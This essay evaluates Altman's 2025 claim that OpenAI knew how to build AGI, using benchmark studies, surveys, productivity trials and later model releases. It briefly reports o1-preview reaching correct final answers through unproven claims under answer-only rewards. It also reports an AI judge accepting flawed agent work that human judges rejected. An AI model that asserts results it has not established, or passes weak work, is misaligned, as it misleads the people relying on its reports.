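The results for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, are as bad as Marcus suggests, but those for OpenAI's models are more mixed. Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered o1-preview's score by about 3 points and made almost no difference to GPT-4o's. Other researchers have also challenged the statistics behind the comparison between the original and new questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that under their critics' assumptions, the drops in score are not statistically significant.

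The irrelevant sentence caused real errors. In another question, a shopper buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off today's prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. But a model that can reason might also be misled by such a sentence, because most school exercises require every number they give. The researchers argued that a child who understood the mathematics would not be so inconsistent, but they did not test any children.

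The table also contains some evidence in Altman's favor. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on questions with the irrelevant sentence than on those with only new names and numbers, while o1-preview scored 15 points lower. OpenAI had halved the drop in one generation of models, apparently through the kind of training it was now relying on.

### Altered competition problems

The other study of distribution shift that Marcus cited used problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. He wrote that o1 did 30% worse when researchers made minor changes, such as renaming the variables. The figure comes from an early version of *Putnam-AXIOM*, by Gulati et al., which had 236 problems and altered versions of 52 of them. The figure is for o1-preview, not the finished o1.

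*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda et al., 2025), the longer version published that summer, used 522 problems and altered 100 of them. The researchers changed only the variable names and wording in 63, and changed the numbers as well in the other 37. One problem is to find how many points on a grid can never be the end of a certain kind of spiral. Enlarging the grid so that its coordinates ran to 4,680 instead of 2,011 changed the answer from 10,053 to 23,398, so a model that had memorized the old answer would get the new problem wrong.

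The drop looks smaller in the longer version's full table of results, where o1-preview solved 51% of the 100 original problems and 43% of the altered ones, a relative fall of 16%. The text gives 17%, but the abstract gives 46.8%, which cannot be right if the table is correct. The abstract's figure also divides the drop by o1-preview's score on all 522 problems (41.9%) instead of its score on the 100 that the researchers altered.

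Gulati and colleagues think memorization explains the drops, since the old Putnam problems and their solutions are widely available online. To see what memorization looks like, they trained another model on the original problems. Its score on those rose from 23% to 80%, while its score on the altered versions rose only from 12% to 33%. The gap between o1-preview's two scores was much smaller. Its training data probably included some of the original problems, but it solved 43% of the altered versions, which it could not have been trained on. That was about twice as many as GPT-4o solved.

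The study found another weakness, which Marcus did not mention: o1-preview often reached the correct answer through claims it never proved. In a problem from 2022, it showed that a number could be at most 2n, then gave n as the answer without proving it. The answer was correct, but a human marker would have given it little credit. This fault is predictable in a model whose training rewards correct final answers, and it matters when a client needs to know why an answer is right.

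Both studies tested models from the autumn of 2024, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The problem had shrunk by 2026 but had not gone away. In April of that year Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's models were "absolutely superhuman" at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). Brockman had reason to play down these weaknesses, so his admission is better evidence than further criticism from Marcus would be.

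### Common sense

Marcus called the models' common sense "still dodgy" and linked to a review he had just written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He gave Hoffmann the example of river-crossing puzzles, in which someone has to ferry people or animals across in a small boat. The models' solutions resemble correct ones but contain absurd steps because, in his view, the models have no real idea what a man or a boat is.

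Gary Marcus's critics reply that he has been publishing lists of such failures for years and that newer models keep solving the problems on them. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews his earlier lists. In January 2020, Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and took them as a sign that researchers should try other approaches. GPT-3 could later solve most of them. He then listed 15 problems for GPT-3, most of which GPT-4 could solve. The post also criticizes him for basing his latest criticism on the free version of ChatGPT, which was not OpenAI's best.

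That is a good record for the models, and it is evidence against treating any particular mistake as permanent. It does not prove that the models now have common sense, since each list became public and OpenAI could have trained on it or on similar problems. Marcus has proposed a test that is harder to train for. In his 2014 "comprehension challenge", a system would watch a new movie and explain why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that models might sometimes get this "sort of right", but far less reliably than an average person.

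### Doubts about o1 and o3

Three of the eight problems were about OpenAI's evidence for its newest models. Marcus thought some of o1's benchmark results might be fragile or hard to replicate. He suspected that o1's best results came from large amounts of specially generated training data, which OpenAI could not produce for more open-ended work. He also pointed out that OpenAI had announced o3 without a clean test on problems unlike those in its training.

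Many researchers shared his worry about benchmarks. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers and found that 75% of those who answered the questions on evaluation thought a lack of rigor in testing AI systems was holding back research, while 8% disagreed (AAAI, 2025). Respondents most often blamed a lack of suitable methods. The survey was about the field in general, not o1.

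The point about training data again depends on whether a computer can mark the work. Marcus pointed to OpenAI's own reports, in which o1-preview had little or no advantage over older models on some language tasks. The main counterexample, OpenAI's deep research agent, appeared a few weeks after his reply.

Marcus was right about o3, which OpenAI had trained on most of the public practice puzzles for the model's best-known test. But the lack of a test on unfamiliar problems didn't mean o3 would fail one. Anyone could try it on such problems after OpenAI released it in April 2025.

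### Slowing returns and invented facts

Marcus also argued that making models larger was bringing smaller and smaller improvements, as he had predicted in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Six weeks after Altman's post, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI after roughly half a trillion dollars of investment.

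Marcus had a good case about pretraining, and Bob McGrew and Ilya Sutskever, both formerly of OpenAI, held much the same view. But by January 2025 OpenAI was also relying on reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which mattered most to Altman's claim. Marcus was much less definite about these than his reputation suggests. In a short note, he wrote that he expected longer thinking to be very expensive, and unreliable wherever OpenAI could not generate enough training data, and that it was "anybody's guess what happens next".

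The last problem on his list was hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Marcus had explained the cause in 2001. A database stores a person's birthplace in one spot, and a lookup either finds the entry or finds nothing. A neural network has no separate records. It spreads what it has learned across its internal numbers and builds each answer afresh, so it can mix up two people or fill a gap with something plausible.

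AAAI gives much the same explanation, under the name "reconstructive memory", and describes the main remedies. Engineers can train a model further on reliable documents from the relevant field, or have it search for documents and base its answer on what it finds. Searching helps, but a model that searches the whole web can pick up errors and even repeat satire as fact. The report calls factual accuracy and trustworthiness the largest topic in AI research and says that most scientists do not expect a solution soon.

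In December 2025, nearly a year after his reply to Altman, Marcus was still making the same complaint, saying that models hallucinate even when told not to, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Neither he nor AAAI gave an error rate, so their claims are evidence that the problem persisted, but not of how much it had shrunk.

### Better scores without a principled solution

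Marcus concluded that nobody had a principled solution to even one of these problems. That can stay true however much the models improve, as the 1998 networks show. If he had added odd numbers to their training, they would probably have stopped failing on odd numbers. But they still would not have learned the rule, and a number with more digits than any in the training set might have exposed another gap. Training on most of the internet fills a vast number of such gaps, and those that remain are rarer and harder to find in advance.

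This makes his argument difficult to refute but also limits what it can prove. A model could pass every test on every list he has written and still lack a principled solution in his sense. Under OpenAI's charter, a system need only outperform people at most economically valuable work to qualify as AGI, whether it has grasped a rule or merely seen enough examples. People are also worse at unfamiliar problems than at familiar ones, and nobody denies them general intelligence for it.

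The argument is stronger against the charter's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous." If a lawyer can't tell where a program will make mistakes, she has to read every contract it drafts. A principled solution would let her know where she could trust it. Without one, OpenAI would need a long track record showing that mistakes on unfamiliar work were too rare to matter, and it didn't have one in January 2025.

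Marcus suggests combining neural networks with classical AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols. His favorite example is AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind. But he told Hoffmann that this combination would not be enough for AGI either, and that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more".

### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted sign of doubt among researchers also comes from the AAAI survey, published in March 2025. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

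Some of the coverage changed the question the researchers had answered. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that they doubted scaling up large language models would produce human-level intelligence. That is narrower than "current AI approaches", which also include systems that learn from video or by controlling robots. According to Landymore's headline, the researchers called the industry's spending a dead end, but a method that never leads to AGI can still produce something people want to buy.

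AAAI received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, with about 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% may therefore be a share of fewer than 475 people. If between 36% and 55% of respondents answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 130 to 200 people.

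AAAI's respondents also tended to pick topics close to their own work. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their research, and 62% thought that symbolic techniques of the kind Marcus favors would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons like a person. At least among these respondents, Marcus is less isolated than his reputation as a lone critic suggests.

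The survey does not test Altman's claim directly. Its questions were about scaling up current approaches, while Altman had said only that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. A researcher could believe both that scaling would fail without new ideas and that OpenAI had those ideas. It is also unclear whether o1's training, which was only a few months old, counted as a current approach. Most respondents had no access to OpenAI's unpublished work.

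Most of these researchers doubted that further scaling could fill the gaps in OpenAI's research plan. Their doubt bears on the claim if, as seems most likely, Altman expected scaling to fill them. The 24 experts who wrote the report also named some gaps, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists as long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning, interaction with the real world, and humanlike memory for particular events. Jerry Tworek also named continual learning as a gap when he left OpenAI.

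Respondents were also less attached to the goal of AGI than OpenAI was. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights the finding that 77% would prioritize AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. This finding concerns researchers' priorities rather than whether they can build AGI.

In an older and larger survey, which Time reported alongside Altman's claim, more than 2,700 AI researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2027, if science continued without interruption. They considered this unlikely within about two years of the claim, but far from impossible. Altman had given no date, so the estimate did not contradict him.

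### Rival laboratories and other critics

Few of the other well-known figures in this debate were speaking about Altman's sentence. Time quoted Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, on the related question of whether AGI is possible on today's hardware. He said the uncertainty was so high that any categorical declaration seemed "ungrounded", and gave robotics as one reason. Suleyman had a commercial reason to hope that AGI was far off, because of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. His point about uncertainty is still sensible, and it counts against a confident denial as much as a confident claim.

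Time found more optimism among OpenAI's competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had both said that AI systems could outsmart humans by 2026. Time did not present either of them as endorsing OpenAI's claim to know how to build AGI, and both ran companies that were raising money to build it themselves. Their forecasts show that Altman was not unusually optimistic for the head of an AI laboratory.

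Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been a little more cautious. He also thinks AGI is a matter of years away, but has said that it may need one or two more breakthroughs. His position is close to the research plan Altman described in November 2024 and much weaker than the claim Altman published in January.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought OpenAI was taking the wrong approach. He had argued for years that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works, and that human-level AI needs a different design. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, had declined to call o3 AGI two weeks before Altman's post. By his standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Marcus's lists are an informal version of the same test.

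Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether AGI is a useful milestone. They argue that a new technology changes the economy only as fast as companies and institutions learn to use it, which can take decades. If so, OpenAI could be right about how to build AGI and still be wrong about how soon it would affect the economy.

Marcus later gained an unexpected ally in Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" had become the standard argument for relying on computing power over clever design. Buntz reports that Sutton has since turned against language models and saluted Marcus for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs". His praise did not extend to Marcus's proposal to bring back symbols and rules.

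Zvi Mowshowitz took the claim as a serious forecast, and Marcus drew the opposite conclusion. Both were responding to the same few sentences in the post, and neither had seen the research behind the claim.

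## Did AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025?

Altman gave no date for AGI. But in the sentence after the claim, he wrote that OpenAI believed the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies", a forecast that can now be compared with what happened.

### A weak test and a strong test

The word "may" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Even if no agent had done any work in 2025, it could still have been true in January that one might. Altman also gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast as they would a weather forecast.

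Altman's other words are also vague. "First" could mean a few agents at a few firms. "Materially" could mean enough to affect an investor's decision, as in accounting, or only enough for people to notice. "Output" could refer to the quantity, quality or price of what a company produces, and "companies" could mean two startups or half the economy.

If we ignore "may", the sentence contains two forecasts, and each needs its own test. The weak test is whether, by the end of 2025, some companies were routinely giving agents multi-step work that they would otherwise have paid a person to do. The strong test is whether agents changed companies' output enough to be visible in the results of more than a few unusual firms.

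Altman's next post, *Three Observations*, suggests that he expected something closer to the weak test. He wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers", and that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. He imagined a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but with "lots of human supervision and direction". He thought the effect would come from the number of agents, since a company could run a thousand or a million of them.

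### What OpenAI released

OpenAI started small in mid-January 2025, adding a feature called Tasks to ChatGPT that could send reminders and news summaries. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*, described it as the company's first version of an agent. That description is generous, since Tasks offered little more than scheduled alerts and web search. Four more substantial products followed.

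| Product | Release in 2025 | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | January | Use a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, for example to fill in a form or place an order |
| Deep research | February | Search the web for several minutes or longer and write a report with sources |
| Codex | May | Work on a programming task in a copy of the user's code, run tests and propose changes |
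| ChatGPT agent | July | Combine Operator's browsing with deep research's reports, and use a virtual computer to make files such as spreadsheets |

According to The AI Corner, about a week after deep research was released, Altman said that it "does about 5% of all tasks in the economy", which he called a "vibes based" figure. Only subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan could use it at the time, so he must have meant tasks it was able to do rather than tasks it was already doing. That ability changes a company's output only when someone gives the tool the work.

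In a June interview with Garry Tan, transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman said that using Codex or deep research was like having "a very junior employee" who can work on something for a short time. The user hands over a task, the agent comes back with a proposal, and the user decides whether it is good enough. Altman thought a large share of the world's work could be done at a computer in chunks of a few hours like this.

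That is a fair description of a worker of some kind. Six days earlier, in a post called *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had written that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". But someone has to check and correct a junior employee's work, and Altman gave no figures for how long that takes.

### Programmers with and without AI

Programming was the most promising place to look for productivity gains, because agents were best at it and software can often test their work. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 programmers between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, most an hour or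 two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saves time. The programmers expected −24%. Economists and machine learning experts, whom the researchers also asked, expected −39% and −38%. The result was +19%, which means that a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

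The trial gives reason to doubt any survey in which workers report how much time AI saves them. It is a limited test of Altman's forecast, though. The participants mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and models from Anthropic, so the trial barely tested OpenAI's agents. They also knew their code extremely well, and their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines, had strict standards for new contributions. AI tools have less to offer such programmers than those who are new to the code. An earlier laboratory experiment that the researchers cite found that programmers were 56% faster with AI, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and models' training data includes many examples of those.

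METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were coming into wide use. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time:

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
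| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so on these figures alone AI may have made no difference. But METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip forbade AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which it was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. It also could not measure time well when a programmer had several agents working at once.

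So the second trial provides little evidence of how much time agents saved, but the reason it failed is good evidence that agents passed the weak test. By late 2025, some professionals would turn down paid work on their own projects if they had to do half of it without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. They could be wrong about their speed, as the first group was, but a company that gives an agent work is using it as a worker whether or not the company benefits. METR also mentions that Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the commits, or saved sets of changes, on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

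Agents therefore passed the weak test in programming. Some of the best evidence comes from a competitor's product, but it still counts because Altman wrote of "the first AI agents" without limiting them to OpenAI's.

### Whole projects

In other kinds of computer work, agents were much less useful on their own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for clients on the hiring site Upwork. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges compared its work with the professional's. A project counted as automated only if a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's version as at least as good.

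At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists ChatGPT agent at 1.25%, or three projects. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December, reached 2.5%, and the best score by any model from 2025 was 3.75%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly half of the failures, the work was poor, with drawings or models that looked like a child's or an amateur's. In more than a third, something was missing, such as the end of a video. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

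This test is harder than Altman's "very junior employee" standard. A junior designer would also fail many of these projects if their first attempt had to match a professional's, with no chance to revise it. The benchmark also leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients and some work that is hard to judge in a web browser, including back-end programming, where agents might have done better. The scores show that a company in 2025 could rarely hand an agent a whole project and send the result to a customer, but agents may still have been useful in offices.

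Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year after the launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Part of the increase may come from better conditions. The agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget, and a second agent criticized the work until it approved it or the budget ran out.

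People still had to check the agents' work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and show what it would look like. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open the model to find this out. A company that uses agents to check other agents' work would miss many such failures.

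Even a high score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a real job is working out what needs doing. To get closer to real work, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested newer versions, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If the best models of late 2026 fell short of that standard, the agents of 2025 could only have joined the workforce as assistants.

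### From faster workers to company output

The strong test is about what companies produce, and a company can have much faster workers without producing much more. Suppose a software firm's programmers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120. If agents double what the programmers write, the firm can still release only 120 changes, 20% more than before. If customers don't care about the extra features, sales may not rise at all.

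Even programmers' output is easy to overstate. Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI raised measures such as lines of code, commits and proposed changes by 14% to 51%. They object that these measures can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI can make code longer or lead people to split one piece of work into several.

A company can also use agents to do the same work with fewer people, which raises its output per worker but not its total output. In principle this would show up as layoffs, but companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI", whether or not AI was the reason. He still thought the threat to jobs was real.

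In October 2026, Hong and colleagues observed that models keep mastering new benchmarks while their economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attributed this gap to the benchmarks, which often include only tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. If they are right, the rising scores of 2025 were a poor measure of how much companies benefited from agents.

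The US Census Bureau regularly asks a broad sample of American businesses whether they use AI, and in 2025 only a minority said yes. The question covers AI of any kind, so the share using agents must have been smaller. Most American firms were not using AI at all, so AI agents of their own could not have changed their output.

On this evidence, the strong forecast probably failed. None of these studies measured the output of whole companies, but a large effect is unlikely because most firms were not using AI and agents could rarely finish a project alone. Agents may have materially increased output at a few software companies in 2025, which would be enough on the most literal reading of "first", but none of the studies identifies such a company.

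### Altman's explanation

Altman came close to conceding this in August 2026, on a podcast hosted by David Senra. Senra asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year when every company was up for grabs. According to *Altman ammette* (Bai, 2026), the fullest account of the exchange, Altman partly disagreed. He thought many software companies were open to challenge, but not all companies.

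Altman then said he had been wrong about the speed, having expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* quotes him as saying that "the economy just has so much inertia" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this because it would make the transition smoother.

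Altman admitted less than some of the headlines suggested. Bai notes that he did not say how late things were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong. Altman did not mention the sentence about agents, and the expectation he described dates from 2023. But he made the same kind of mistake both times, expecting companies to change soon after the technology appeared.

Altman blamed habits and product design. He recalled that people kept going to Blockbuster, the video rental chain, after Netflix started mailing DVDs. He also compared AI in 2026 to smartphones before the iPhone, when nearly all the needed parts existed but nobody had combined them in the right product. He said that even he still copies and pastes between messaging apps and scrolls through his inbox for the least painful message to open, although he has Codex.

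This explanation is surely partly right. A tool can be ready years before most companies have reorganized their work around it, which fits well with the low share of firms using AI in 2025. But the agents also failed at the work itself. In the freelance projects, nobody had to change a habit or learn a new product. The researchers gave the agents clear instructions, files and tools, and the best agent at launch still failed on 234 of 240 projects. Some companies were slow to adopt agents because their staff were reluctant to change how they worked, and others because the agents could not yet do the work.

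### What this means for the claim about AGI

OpenAI could have known how to build AGI even if the strong forecast failed. Agents are only the third of OpenAI's five levels, and a company can know how to build something and still misjudge when a much simpler version will be ready. Even a finished AGI might take years to change what companies produce, for the reasons Altman gave Senra.

Success would not have confirmed the claim either. Spreadsheets changed the output of accounting departments, but nobody thinks they were a step towards general intelligence. If coding agents had doubled every software company's output in 2025, OpenAI would have shown that it could automate much of one occupation under supervision. The charter's definition of AGI requires highly autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

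The results count against the claim only on its strongest reading, that OpenAI had a complete recipe for AGI in January 2025. With such a recipe, OpenAI should have been able to predict fairly precisely what its agents could do by December, since they would have been an early stage of it. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is what we would expect from someone with a research plan.

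## Did later models show that OpenAI knew the way?

OpenAI's models improved a great deal between January 2025 and December 2026. To judge Altman's claim by them, we need to ask whether the improvement came from methods OpenAI already had when he wrote, and whether the result is AGI under the charter definition. These are separate questions because OpenAI could reach AGI by methods it had not foreseen, or follow its plan exactly and still fall short.

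### How much more capable the models became

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two tests, which nearly every model failed when they were introduced, show how much changed in that time.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of a few dozen research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 98%. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in the meantime, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large. Reasoning models should do best on tests like this one, because a computer can easily check the answers.

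ARC Prize, which also organized the grid puzzles on which o3 had done so well, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts a model into small games without instructions, and the model has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% at release. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

To play a game, a model needs a program called a harness, which shows it each new screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a model's context, the text it has in front of it while it works. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, as EconoTimes'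 *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) pointed out. A long game fills the context with old moves, so software that keeps the useful parts can stop the model from losing track of the rules it has worked out. This probably explains most of the 37-point difference.

ARC Prize treats the lower figure, 62.7%, as the fair one for comparing models, and even that is far above 0.5%. The higher figure still matters for Altman's claim, because the charter is about systems, and a model with good memory software is a system.

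Astra's results on ordinary computer work are good but less spectacular. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using everyday software, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also wants its models to do AI research. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. A person also had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Such a system could save a research group a lot of time, but it needs help too often to count as highly autonomous.

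OpenAI's models kept improving in the autumn. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls its new frontier model. It scored 5.2 points higher than the September model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It was also the first model OpenAI had released that it classed as "High" for AI self-improvement, which concerns how far a model can speed up AI research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the classification and praised the company for admitting it.

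Capability clearly rose. In September, an unreleased OpenAI system produced what the company presented as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not expected to see this so soon.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its methods

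OpenAI has published little about how it made Astra. In its announcement, it credits years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but those terms cover broad areas of work. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the model came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas. Fried also reported that, for the first time, other models played a significant part in supervising the training.

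These details fit almost any account of what OpenAI knew in January 2025. They don't include how OpenAI designed the network, what data it used or how it divided the computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. "Supervising" could mean that other models graded Astra's answers, which would help with work that has no answer key, or that they monitored the training for faults.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more useful disclosure on 22 November 2026, when he published measurements of how well the company's pretrained models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He argues that later methods mainly make use of what the model has already learned in pretraining.

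The measure he uses is log-perplexity. A model reads a text and, before each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 20%, its score on them would be (0.69 + 1.61) / 2 = 1.15. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token is e raised to minus the score.

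| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown; OpenAI expects further new abilities |

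The scores and abilities come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the probabilities follow from the formula. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The middle column shows that the typical probability of the correct token rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Most tokens are easy to predict, so later improvements have to come from the hard ones, where predicting the next step of a proof or program may require understanding it.

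### Did the gains of 2025 come from known methods?

Pachocki's graph gives Altman's claim some support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in how well they predict text. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what it did after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

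OpenAI had announced o1 and o3 before Altman wrote *Reflections*, so it already had the method behind most of the 2025 gains. In January 2025, outside researchers could reasonably have doubted that this method would keep working for another year, but it did. On this evidence, Altman was right about the next stage of progress toward AGI.

But the graph may understate how much pretraining contributed. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and a model scores 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If a new system divides the same text into 95 longer tokens and the model predicts the text exactly as well as before, the total is still 90 but the score per token rises to 0.95, which makes the model look worse. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve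 is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. This improvement supports OpenAI's claim less well, because the company's newest evidence in January 2025 was about reinforcement learning and test-time compute. If Pachocki is right that pretraining supplies the intelligence, the largest advances of 2026 came from pretraining, the older method.

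One model, GPT-4.5, is evidence in Altman's favor. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and it scores about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. OpenAI must have trained all or most of it by the time Altman made his claim, so he would have known that a much larger model still predicted text better, even if outsiders said scaling had hit a wall. But GPT-4.5 was too expensive for everyday use, so OpenAI still had to find a cheaper way to reach the same quality.

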